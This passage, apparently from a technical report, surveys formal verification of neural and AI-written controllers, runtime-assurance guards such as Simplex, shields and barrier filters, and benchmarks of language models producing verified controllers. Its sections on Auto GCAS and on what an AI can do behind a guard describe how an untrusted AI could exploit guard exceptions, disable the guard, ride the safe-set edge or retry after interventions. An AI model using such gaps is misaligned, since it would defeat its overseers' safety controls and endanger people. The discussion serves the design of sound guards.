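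That guarantee has two large gaps. It holds only while the drone stays inside the certified region, and the proof doesn't show that it stays there. Some simulated flights left the region and came back. The model also puts no limit on the controller's commands, and without its actuator's limit, even the toy plant would return to zero from any distance.

| Work | Plant | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | What the proof covers | Time |
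|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | 2 of 8 units | Settling, in a set within 0.75 m and 90° of tilt | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar drone with lidar | 8, including 4 estimation errors | 2 of 8, plus an estimator of the same size | Settling, in a set within 0.1 m of the target height and 36° of tilt | 8.9 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | Neural network | Reaching a small set around the target, from 330 times the earlier volume | 21 hours |
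| Li and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | Neural network | Staying in one set | 58 hours |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Drone with simplified flight equations | 6 | 24, 48 and 24 units | 20 steps, from a cube 1 m wide | 20 rounds of bound propagation |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint arm | 4 | 4 of 64 units | Lyapunov conditions wherever both joints are within 22.5° | 53 minutes, with training of the certificate |
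| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic in a ten-node network | 10 | No controller | Lyapunov conditions at all infection levels | 77 seconds, with training of the certificate |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 10 | 2 of 32 units | Flights converging, while within 10 m and 22.5° of roll and pitch | 11 minutes, with all training |

The times come from different computers and support different claims, so they give only a rough idea of which problems are hard.

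### Why each variable adds so much work

Hyperlyve's pieces multiply with each added variable, much as a bound-propagation verifier's cells do. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a result that a typical network with m units and p inputs has a number of pieces that grows like

m^p / p!

With 100 units, the formula gives 5,000 pieces for two variables, about 1.4 billion for six and about 28 trillion for ten.

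A better algorithm probably can't remove this growth in general, because checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete, as Yarbrough and colleagues prove. A single counterexample quickly shows that a certificate is wrong, but every known method for confirming a correct one requires work that grows exponentially in the worst case.

The worst case isn't typical, and the number of variables can be a poor guide to difficulty. The four-variable arm took Hyperlyve about 40 times as long as the ten-variable epidemic model. The arm's joints affect each other's motion in complicated ways, and its controller is a large network. The epidemic model has simple equations and needed a certificate of only 24 units, which had 107 pieces.

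Harapanahalli and colleagues' drone is also simple for a system with ten variables. Its accelerations depend only on its thrust and two tilt angles, so it flies the same way wherever it is. The researchers divided the region along only those two angles, which produced 100 cells.

For each cell, the verifier has to check a ten-by-ten grid of numbers, each of which could lie anywhere in a range. Trying every combination of extremes would take 2^100 checks. A theorem from 1994 cuts this to 2^10, or 1,024, which a graphics card can do in parallel. The number of checks still doubles with each added variable, and would pass a trillion at 40 variables.

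Tighter bounds take a little more computation per cell, but they can greatly reduce the number of cells the verifier has to check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which calls verification the main challenge in this field, derives such bounds from the slope and curvature of the functions involved. With simple interval bounds, the verifier had to split the toy plant's cell from x = 2 to x = 3 into quarters. At the middle of that cell, V falls by 2.25, and the size of the fall changes by at most 0.64 per unit of x anywhere in the cell. The edges are half a unit away, so V falls by at least 2.25 - 0.32 = 1.93 throughout, and the whole cell passes without being split.

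### Splitting the proof or weakening the claim

An assume-guarantee proof divides a plant into parts and verifies each one on the assumption that the others stay within set bounds. For example, suppose two toy plants disturb each other slightly, so that near the target x becomes 0.5x + 0.1y and y becomes 0.5y + 0.1x each second. If y stays within 1 of zero and x is within 1 now, x will be within 0.6 a second later. The same argument works for y if x stays within 1. If both start within 1, each step preserves both assumptions, so they hold forever and the reasoning isn't circular. A hundred such plants in a ring would need a hundred small proofs instead of one proof with a hundred variables.

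The method fails when the plants are strongly coupled. Suppose that each second x becomes 0.5x + 0.6y and y becomes 0.5y - 0.6x. The plants always settle, and their combined distance from the target shrinks by 22% a second. But from x = y = 1, x rises to 1.1, which breaks the assumption the proof for y relies on, so someone has to analyze the two plants together.

A proof can also be split into stages. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) does this for a simulated spacecraft whose controller learned by trial and error, using a sequence of certificates that together show the spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behavior. For the toy plant, one certificate could cover the range from 4.9 to 1.43, where the actuator is at its limit, and a simpler one could cover the rest. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace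 Controllers* (2024), which applies such certificates to docking in two dimensions, describes its task and controller as more complex than any in earlier formally verified work.

Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for a limited time. Their verifier starts with the possible starting states and computes a set that must contain every state one step later, then two steps later, and so on. It can ignore states the plant never visits, but each set is a little too large, and the excess builds up. For example, if the toy plant starts with x between 1 and 1.4, then after four seconds x is between 0.06 and 0.09. A crude verifier that bounds 1.2x and the push separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same x, can only prove that x is between about -2.5 and 2.7.

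The researchers therefore penalize loose bounds during training. They trained two controllers for a wheeled vehicle described by three variables, giving this penalty a different weight in each. The controllers drove the vehicle almost identically, but one had much tighter bounds. An AI that designs controllers could also penalize loose bounds, so that it chooses a design that is easy to verify from among equally good ones.

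A proof that covers a limited number of steps can sometimes be extended to all later steps. In another run with the wheeled vehicle, the set of states for step 23 fitted inside the set for step 22. Any state in the step 22 set therefore leads to a state in the same set, so the vehicle can never leave that set.

Checking only a limited time span also makes it reasonable to try larger plants. One test problem in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is a 12-variable drone whose controller has three layers of 64 units, with a time span of 50 steps, or five seconds. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about tightening the set of possible states computed at each step, and its example is a six-variable drone.

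Probabilistic claims take less computation to verify only if sampling replaces the exhaustive check. The supermartingale certificates from the previous section prove only a probability, but a verifier must confirm their conditions throughout the region, so the computation still grows with the number of variables. With random sampling, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of variables. If a million independent random starts all reach the target, then with 99% confidence fewer than five starts in a million fail.

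The evidence for the hardest systems therefore tends to be statistical. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) tested its controller for a drone under changing outside forces from a million random starting states, and the drone settled every time. But Li and colleagues' 12-variable drone shows that a certificate can be wrong even when every sampled flight succeeds.

### Learned models and cameras

All the proofs in the table assume that the plant's equations are fully known. Abate distinguishes such plants from those with uncertain parameters or hidden variables, and from black-box components, which people can study only by recording their inputs and outputs. When the equations are missing, someone has to fit a model to data, and the proof applies to the real plant only if it also covers the model's possible errors.

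Suppose engineers measure the toy plant's growth rate and find only that it is between 15% and 25% a second. The true envelope would end at 6.67 if the rate were 15% and at 4 if it were 25%. The proof has to hold in both cases, so the proven envelope can extend no further than 4. More data would narrow the range and widen the proven envelope, provided that the plant behaves the same way in states the engineers didn't measure.

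Proofs that start from data have so far covered smaller systems. Yang and colleagues note that a 2022 method for unknown systems handled only two variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a three-variable example, a simulated iron ball held at a set height. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions, and the controller recovered from more states than the proof guarantees.

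Cameras are even harder to include in a proof than lidar. Yang and colleagues could include lidar because each distance it measures can be calculated from the drone's height and tilt with a short formula. No such formula exists for the thousands of pixels in a photograph, which also depend on the weather, the light and whatever is in view. The researchers leave images to future work.

One approach is to train a second network that draws the image a camera would produce for a given state, then verify the two networks as one. The combined network has only a few inputs, such as an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. Hyperlyve's speed tests include TaxiNet, which comes from research of this kind. It has two inputs and seven layers, and Hyperlyve listed its 280,217 pieces in 78 seconds. This suggests that network size isn't the main obstacle, though the test didn't prove anything about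 an aircraft. The harder problem is that the proof covers only images the second network can draw, which may not include a puddle or a strange shadow on the real taxiway.

### The distance to an industrial plant

An oil refinery has hundreds of control loops and thousands of measured quantities. None of these methods could verify all of that as one system, and faster computers alone are unlikely to change this because the computation needed grows so quickly with the size of the system.

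A single loop, by contrast, may involve only two or three variables. For a PID controller that holds the level in a tank, these are the tank's level, the accumulated error and perhaps the position of a valve. Verifiers already handle plants of that size in seconds or minutes. The main thing missing is a trustworthy model of the tank and its valve, with limits on how wrong it can be.

The simulated plants are also simpler than real ones. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty about where the drone starts, but not for wind or sensor noise. Harapanahalli and colleagues' controller sets the drone's rates of rotation directly, as if the motors responded instantly. Models like these also leave out the flexing and computer delays that mattered on the X-29. Including such effects would add variables or disturbances, so a realistic model of a small drone could be harder to verify than the ten-variable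 one.

Loops in a refinery also affect one another through shared steam, power and material. If these effects are weak, engineers could verify the loops separately and combine the results with assume-guarantee proofs. If the effects are strong, the loops need a joint proof, and a group with more than about ten variables would be larger than any system in the table.

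## Can a verified shield make an unverified controller safe?

Verifiers take minutes or hours to check controllers with at most a few hundred units, so they can't feasibly check a frontier model that chooses actions itself. But operators may not need to check the model if a small guard, such as the toy plant's runtime shield, stops every dangerous action. The proof then only has to cover the guard. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It works for the dangers listed in the guard's specification, as long as the plant behaves as the world model predicts. The AI still controls the plant within the limits the guard enforces.

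### Switching to a backup

The oldest of these designs, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and has four parts. A main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes actions. A backup controller is simpler and comes with a proof. A monitor watches the plant, and a switching rule decides which controller's action reaches the actuator. ARIA's current thesis uses much the same design.

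*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such guards, gives a basic version of the rule. At each step, the monitor calculates the state the plant would reach under the proposed action. If that state is in a safe set, the action goes through; otherwise, the backup acts.

The engineers must choose a safe set of states that the plant never leaves while the backup is in control. The monitor lets the main controller's action through only if it leads to a state in this set. Otherwise the backup acts, which also keeps the plant in the set because of how the engineers chose it. So the plant stays in the set forever, and the proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works.

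The safe set must leave out states from which no backup controller can keep the system safe, such as those beyond 5 in the toy plant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall.

The designer also has to decide when to return control of the plant to the main controller. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional design never returns it, and little earlier work had addressed doing so. Returning control as soon as the plant is safe again can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

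### When the guard must brake

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and they take effect 0.5 seconds after the guard's sensor takes a measurement. That delay covers sensing, computing and switching. The car travels 10 m during the delay and then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so the guard must act no later than 50 m from the obstacle. In general, the distance d must satisfy

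d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, τ the delay and b the braking. If the guard acted at 45 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

The proof must show that the car still has enough room at every later moment. After one second of braking, the car has slowed to 15 m/s and used 17.5 m of its 40 m. The remaining 22.5 m is exactly the distance it needs to stop from 15 m/s. The same algebra works at every speed down to zero.

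The proof must also allow for whatever the main controller does before the brakes take effect. The 50 m figure is correct only if the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the main controller is accelerating at 2 m/s², the car reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake, and the guard must act at about 54 m.

A guard that checks only every 0.1 seconds needs a further margin. If the car holds its speed and is 51 m away at one check, it will be 49 m away at the next, which is too late. The guard therefore has to act at any check where the distance is below 52 m. If the distance sensor can read 1 m too high, that limit becomes 53 m. On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the limit would be about 77 m even without these extra margins. The engineers must therefore decide which roads the guard is for and design it for the one with the weakest braking.

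### Computing a shield from a specification

A formula gives the car's safe set, but for many plants a program has to compute it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. People write the safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They also supply a coarse model of the plant that lists what could happen next.

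One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 liters a second flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The program treats the task as a game in which one player sets the valve and the other chooses the most harmful flows the model permits. It first marks every state that breaks the specification, then marks every state where every valve setting could lead to a marked state. It repeats this second step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set. The tank's game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

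The resulting shield is easy to check by hand. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 liters, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 liters. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve can reopen, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters.

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. Either way, it blocks an action only if the worst behavior the model allows could then cause a violation.

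Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on the tank, a robot on a grid, a car driving around a block, and the submarine game *Seaquest*. The shielded car never crashed, even early in training, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learners also performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. These are small problems, and the coarse model of the car's surroundings included little more than which walls were nearby.

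The shield has to stay in place after training, so an AI that delivers a policy trained with a shield must deliver the shield too. If the learner proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe replacement, it can learn to keep proposing the unsafe one. Punishing such proposals discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make some.

In this setup, if the plant does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every later action. If the tank sprang a bad leak, for example, the shield could let every action through while the tank drained. A practical shield would need a different rule for that case, such as switching to a backup.

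### Changing the action as little as possible

A Simplex guard lets the car drive at full speed until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function filter intervenes more gradually. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, ignoring the delay for now, h can be the spare stopping distance, d - v²/(2b). At each moment the filter applies the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

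dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

The spare distance can then shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second, so it never falls below zero. For the car, the condition puts a ceiling on the acceleration a:

a ≤ b(γh/v - 1)

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the ceiling changes as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage |
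| 65 m | 25 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0, so the car may hold its speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | -2.5 m/s², half braking |
| 40 m | 0 m | -5 m/s², full braking |

At 65 m, the filter passes a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² unchanged and reduces a proposed 2 m/s² to 1.25 m/s². A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. To handle the 0.5-second delay, the filter has to use the car's predicted position half a second ahead, which moves the point of full braking back to 50 m.

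The proof has to show that some permitted action always exists. For the car, full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more. With several conditions, there may be no action that satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that has to avoid both the ground and a no-fly zone, where two separate guards might command incompatible maneuvers. One solution is to handle the more dangerous boundary first and accept a violation of the other. A combined guard can search for a maneuver that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

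Hobbs and colleagues simulated switching guards and barrier filters on a plant much like this car. The barrier filters were slightly more cautious, but otherwise both types kept the plant to similar states. Barrier filters also run on real machines, including the swarm of small robots that researchers can operate remotely at the Robotarium laboratory.

### Keeping an escape maneuver ready

Both the barrier filter and the basic Simplex guard need a formula or table for the safe set, and finding one gets harder with each added state variable. A predictive filter does part of that work during operation, so engineers only have to find a small set of states in which the plant can stay safely forever. Examples are a car standing still, an aeroplane circling in clear air, and a spacecraft following a safe orbit.

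The filter passes an action only if a simulation of one step of that action, followed by the escape maneuver, stays safe and ends in the small set. Suppose the car is at 53 m and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds. One more step at 20 m/s would leave the car at 51 m, from where it could stop with 1 m to spare, so the filter allows the step. At 51 m, another step would leave the car at 49 m, from where it would overshoot by 1 m. The filter rejects that step and starts the stop that the previous check showed to be safe.

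Because the previous escape plan is always available, operators don't have to trust the program that proposes new ones. In the original Simplex design, they have to trust both the backup and the switching rule. In another version (Mehmood 2021), the backup can be a black box. The decision module checks each sequence of commands the backup submits, and if the check fails, the plant follows the last sequence that passed. An AI could therefore supply the escape plans as well as the ordinary actions. Poor plans would make the plant stop needlessly, but the checker would still reject any that led to a crash.

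The checker's simulation must be accurate and finish in time. The simulation's errors grow the further ahead it runs. The checker also samples the simulated run at separate moments, so a strict proof needs a margin for what might happen between them. But if the plant changes, engineers can update the simulation without recomputing a whole safe set.

### A proved guard for ACAS X

Jeannin and colleagues used proofs to find states in which ACAS X's advice could lead to a near mid-air collision even though better advice was available. In 2016, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues turned related proofs into a guard for ACAS X in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*.

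Their guard divides states into four zones. In the car example, suppose the brakes slow the car at somewhere between 5 and 6 m/s² and the guard checks every 0.1 seconds. Beyond 52 m, the guard can wait. Between 50 and 52 m, it must act immediately. Between about 43 and 50 m, the car might still stop safely if its brakes work well, but this isn't guaranteed. Below 43 m, a crash is certain.

The ACAS X guard has seven escape plans, each with one or two instructions to the pilot. In one plan, the pilot is instructed to descend at 1,500 feet a minute or faster, then at 2,500 or faster. If no plan guarantees 100 feet of vertical separation, the guard picks the plan with the largest worst-case separation.

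Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the guard on simulated encounters that pass through the dangerous states. When the sensors behaved as the proofs assumed, the guard prevented every near mid-air collision. When the researchers added realistic tracking noise, which the proofs didn't cover, about 90% of the encounters ended in a near collision with ACAS X alone and about 45% with the guard added. The rate was lower still with the guard alone.

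In 500,000 more typical encounters with the same noise, the guard reduced the probability of a near collision only from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, and some of that 3.6% reduction could be chance. With TCAS, the probability was 2.78 in 10,000, so replacing it with ACAS X helped far more than adding the guard. The states that the guard protects against are evidently rare in ordinary traffic.

### Guards in fighter aircraft

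Hundreds of F-16 fighters carry Auto GCAS, a system designed to prevent them from flying into the ground. The pilot is the main controller. The system continually predicts the path of a single escape maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the maneuver.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS intervenes based on the aircraft's path, so it works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted. It would presumably also work if a faulty AI were flying.

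In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the ground collisions it is designed to prevent account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, another developer, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. This is good evidence that a simple guard can rescue an aircraft from an unverified controller, although it comes from flight tests and service rather than a proof covering every possible dive.

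The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the guard off. Researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, to find out how late the guard could act. The resulting standard allows an automatic pull-up only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late. The guard stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, at very low speeds, and when a system it relies on has failed. The pilot can also switch it off.

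These exceptions are reasonable for a pilot who wants to survive, but an untrusted AI could exploit them by slowing the aircraft down or beginning a landing approach and then flying into the ground. Designers of a guard for such an AI would have to remove each exception or prove it harmless, and prevent the AI from turning the guard off.

ASTM International, a standards organization, published a technical standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017, and Hobbs and colleagues say its second version opened the way to designs other than switching. They see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certifying controllers that are too complex for the usual methods.

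### What an AI can still do behind a guard

A guard is easier to prove safe than a full controller. Its proof doesn't include the main controller, so a network with billions of weights is no harder to guard than the rule u = -0.7x, and engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof. The guard also only has to keep the plant in safe states, so engineers don't have to prove that the plant reaches its target.

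But the guard must handle any state that the main controller might steer into, and a new controller may reach states that the current one never visits. The guard's proof therefore has to cover those states, which a proof about one fixed controller could ignore. Having many state variables also remains a problem, though predictive filters lessen it.

More seriously, the AI still chooses the actions, so it can exploit anything the specification overlooked, as it could with a gatekeeper that checks individual actions. For example, the braking guard would let an AI drive to the wrong city or brake sharply in front of a truck.

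An untrusted AI could also seek out the edge of the safe set, where small errors matter most. If the distance sensor reads 1 m too high and the engineers left no margin for it, a careful driver would probably never notice, but an AI that approached every obstacle at full speed and relied on the guard to stop it would hit the first one at about 3 m/s. The tests on ACAS X suggest how large this difference can be. In typical encounters the dangerous states hardly affected the collision rate, but in encounters chosen to pass through those states, with noise outside the proof's assumptions, the guard still failed about 45% of the time. An AI trying to cause a collision would try to create encounters that pass through the dangerous states.

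The AI could also try again after each intervention, unless the backup keeps control permanently, as in the traditional Simplex design. Permanent backup control makes sense for an AI that operators suspect of hostility, but it means that one harmless mistake can take a useful controller out of service. Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance is meant to add to people's confidence in the main controller, not to substitute for that confidence. An AI that may be looking for gaps in the guard doesn't warrant it.

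## How well do language models write controllers that pass verification?

Several teams have tested language models that finish their work before the plant starts, rather than choosing actions under a guard while it runs. On small benchmark plants, recent models often produce a controller or certificate that passes verification, especially when a program reports the errors and the model tries again. Some of the most serious failures have come from the specifications. In one experiment, about a quarter of the controllers that a tool had proved correct were not guaranteed to do what the user had asked, because the model had misread the request.

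### What survives in each position

Du and Chan sort published systems into three categories by what the language model does. In category A, the model works offline, and classical tools verify its output before deployment. The finished control loop contains no language model, so every guarantee in control theory remains available, including Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates.

In category B, the model adjusts targets, limits or gains while a certified inner loop controls the plant. The inner loop stays stable, but the plant may settle only near its target, and how near depends on how large the model's errors can be. Suppose bad settings can shift the toy plant's push by at most 0.1. Near the target, x becomes 0.5x plus or minus at most 0.1 each second, so the plant ends up within 0.2 of zero. Engineers call a loop input-to-state stable when bounded errors cause only bounded deviations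 like this. Du and Chan treat a slow answer from the model as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, both of which control engineers already have methods for handling. After a failed call, the inner loop keeps its old setting.

The bound of 0.1 is harder to justify because a filter first has to catch the model's rare large errors. Du and Chan call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem" and see the lack of formal proofs as the field's central open problem. Some filters are also weak. SayCan, a robot planner in category B, screens the model's plans with a learned estimate of which actions are feasible, and that estimate can be wrong.

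In category C, the model chooses the actions and provides no guarantee of its own, so any proof of safety has to come from a runtime guard.

Developers of category A systems mean very different things by verification.

### Proofs about the plant

A language model can leave the control theory to a solver. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called S2C that works this way. A user might ask for a plant that settles within three seconds and resists disturbances well, and one language-model agent turns this request into numbers. The settling time requires deviations to shrink at a rate of at least 1.3 per second, which leaves about 2% of a deviation after three seconds.

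The agent sets an H-infinity bound, which limits how much any pattern of disturbances can affect the plant relative to the size of the disturbances. The toy plant's bound is 2 when the actuator is away from its limits. A steady outside push of 0.1 holds x at 0.2, and no other pattern has a larger effect for its size.

A solver then computes the gains and the certificate together. This joint search is convex because the plants are linear, so it doesn't need a neural network. S2C also simulates 50 runs. If the solver fails or the simulations miss the requirements, another agent revises the numbers and the solver runs again, up to ten times in all.

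With GPT-5, S2C stabilized all 14 benchmark plants and met its specifications within six rounds. A single call to the solver stabilized 57% of them, or 71% with the settling-time condition added. GPT-5 mini did nearly as well as GPT-5, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded on somewhat over 80% of the plants.

These results are less impressive than they look. The plants have only two to four state variables, and 12 of the 14 are stable on their own, so a controller that did nothing would also have stabilized 86% of them. The agent that revises the numbers can relax the user's requirement, so a controller may meet the final specification but not the original one. Like the proof for the ten-variable drone, the proof here ignores actuator limits.

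*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model GPT-5.6 Sol the harder task of writing the certificate itself, along with a control rule if the plant needed one. A program lists the conditions the certificate must meet and sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a proof. The model also writes the Lean proofs.

In one example with two state variables, SMT solvers confirmed three of the four conditions. They ran out of time on the fourth, which included a cosine and had to hold over an unlimited range. The model cited a known result by the wrong name in its first Lean proof and applied a result incorrectly in its second. Lean's error messages identified both mistakes, and the third proof passed.

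The full version of LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems, or 77%, including 8 of 14 new ones with between five and ten state variables. It needed no feedback for 63 of the 81. For the others, the model could propose up to five certificates and spend up to six rounds on each Lean proof. Fossil, which trains neural certificates, could handle 49 of the benchmark systems and verified 8. LLM2Cert verified 38 of the same 49 within the same time limit, although its developers ran the comparison.

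The model repaired many more failed proofs when it received detailed feedback. The researchers took 26 conditions for which the model's first Lean proof had failed. It repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when a program had sorted those messages and added relevant known results.

Most of the 24 unsolved systems ran into time limits. In ten cases, time ran out during a Lean proof, and in six the model produced no usable certificate before the deadline. Only one attempt ended with the model reporting that it couldn't complete a proof. More computing time would probably solve some of these systems, but the checks found a genuine violation in three, which would need a different certificate.

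The model can't pass by changing the statement it has to prove, because it writes only the body of each proof, and a program rejects placeholders and extra assumptions. But SMT solvers confirmed 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 successes, so people must trust those solvers, which are much larger programs than Lean's core, as well as the core itself. Only nine of the conditions concern whether a control rule stays within its limits, which suggests the benchmark mainly tests writing certificates and gives less evidence about designing controllers.

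### Checks on the code

Factory controllers usually run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, typically every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Du and Chan cite Agents4PLC, a 2024 system in which several language-model agents write PLC code and verify it in the same loop. *SemaPLC* (2026) also requires generated code to pass verification.

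Du and Chan group *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) with Agents4PLC, but its check is much weaker and proves nothing about the controller. *Spec2Control* starts from control narratives, which are prose documents that describe how a plant should run and can exceed 500 pages. GPT-5 picks a standard control strategy, chooses ready-made blocks from a library and connects them. Ordinary software then draws the diagram. Another call to the language model checks that the result is complete, and an engineer reviews and tests it.

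In 65 test cases from ten narratives, Spec2Control always identified the right strategy and made 98.6% of the connections correctly. The team, which works for the equipment maker ABB, estimates that the system saves 94% to 96% of the engineers' labour. That may be optimistic, because someone still has to find the errors. One diagram, for a fertilizer reactor, has 32 connections, and if each had an independent 98.6% chance of being right, the whole diagram would be right only about 64% of the time. The true figure may be higher because errors probably cluster, but a single wrong connection can be dangerous. In one narrative, acid is allowed to flow into a reactor only while it is between 20% and 90% full, and a missing connection could remove that protection.

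Readable code is easier to check automatically. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used language models, almost always Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill. The mill rolls a hot slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

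In each round of the search, the model proposes three strategies, picks one and writes the code, with up to three attempts to repair the code if it crashes. It then receives detailed results from eight simulated jobs and tries to improve the controller. The researchers ran this search 52 times, for an average of 14 rounds. Half of the runs found their best controller by the fourth round. The best controller overall, which only one run found, scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. In a larger set of 81 jobs, the best controller broke the mill's force or torque limits 13 times and the hand-written one did so four times.

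The researchers then audited 174 of the controllers, including the best one. The solver Z3 proved that none of them ever requests a thickness below the target, a reduction above the permitted limit or a negative reduction. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. It was this fast partly because the proofs cover only what the controller requests. They don't model how the steel and the mill respond, so a controller can pass and still break the force limits.

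The audit program had serious bugs. It wrongly reported violations for 22 controllers. It also reported proofs that 63 controllers, including the best one, never remove less from a thicker slab, but these proofs were invalid because the program had translated the controllers' code incorrectly. After the researchers fixed it, the program couldn't prove this property for any controller, and random tests found violations in 13. Proofs that depend on a new, custom-built translator therefore deserve less trust than proofs checked by Lean.

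### Proved correct for the wrong requirement

The best steel controller also failed because of a missing requirement. It never finished 5 of the 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, while the hand-written controller failed on 2.

In one of these jobs, the controller had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. It got the slab down to 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, just over the mill's 3.4 mm limit for one pass. The rule for the final pass therefore didn't apply, and another rule set the reduction to 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the controller repeated the same command until the job ran out of passes.

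All three safety proofs were still correct. The controller had the same fault as the rule u = -0.2x, which keeps the toy plant safe by leaving it where it is. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more requirement would have caught the fault: whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, remove at least 1 mm. They also kept four controllers, simulated each job with all of them and used the best result, which reduced the failures from five to one.

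A language model can also misread a requirement that the user did state. The verifier can't detect this, because it checks the controller only against the model's formula. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) measured how often such misreadings occur, using 4,736 English requirements for a simulated vehicle that moves among colored regions. Each requirement was paired with the intended temporal logic formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro translated the requirements, and a synthesis tool tried to build a controller that provably satisfied each translation.

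With one translation per requirement, the tool built a controller for 88.5% of the requirements in the test set. It built about a quarter of the controllers, covering 22.7% of the requirements, from formulas that didn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Some of these controllers may still behave as intended, but their proofs don't show it.

For another 11.8% of the requirements, the translation was stricter than the intended formula. This error is harmless if the tool still builds a controller, because any controller that meets the stricter formula also meets the intended one.

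### Issuing a controller or abstaining

NL2RCtrl combines several readings of the same sentence. For example, "go to blue and then to yellow" could mean that the vehicle may pass through yellow on its way to blue, or that it must stay out of yellow until it has reached blue. A controller that satisfies both readings is correct whichever one the user meant.

The program prompts the language model for ten translations, discards invalid ones and groups the rest by meaning. It then combines the k largest groups into one formula. If the synthesis tool can build a controller for that formula, the program outputs the controller. Otherwise, it outputs none. A larger k covers more possible meanings but makes the formula harder to satisfy.

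To choose k, Bayat and Jungers use 300 calibration cases for which they know the intended formula. For each k, they count the cases in which the program issues a controller from a formula that doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. They choose the smallest k for which

(bad cases + 1) / (300 + 1) ≤ the risk limit

The extra 1 counts the next, unseen case as bad. With a limit of 15%, the calibration set can contain at most 44 bad cases. If no k meets the limit, the program always abstains. Bayat and Jungers prove that the probability that this procedure issues a controller violating the intended requirement is at most the chosen limit.

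The table shows the results on 826 test cases. A controller counts as unguaranteed if its formula doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

| Risk limit | Requirements that got a controller | Requirements that got an unguaranteed controller | Unguaranteed share of issued controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
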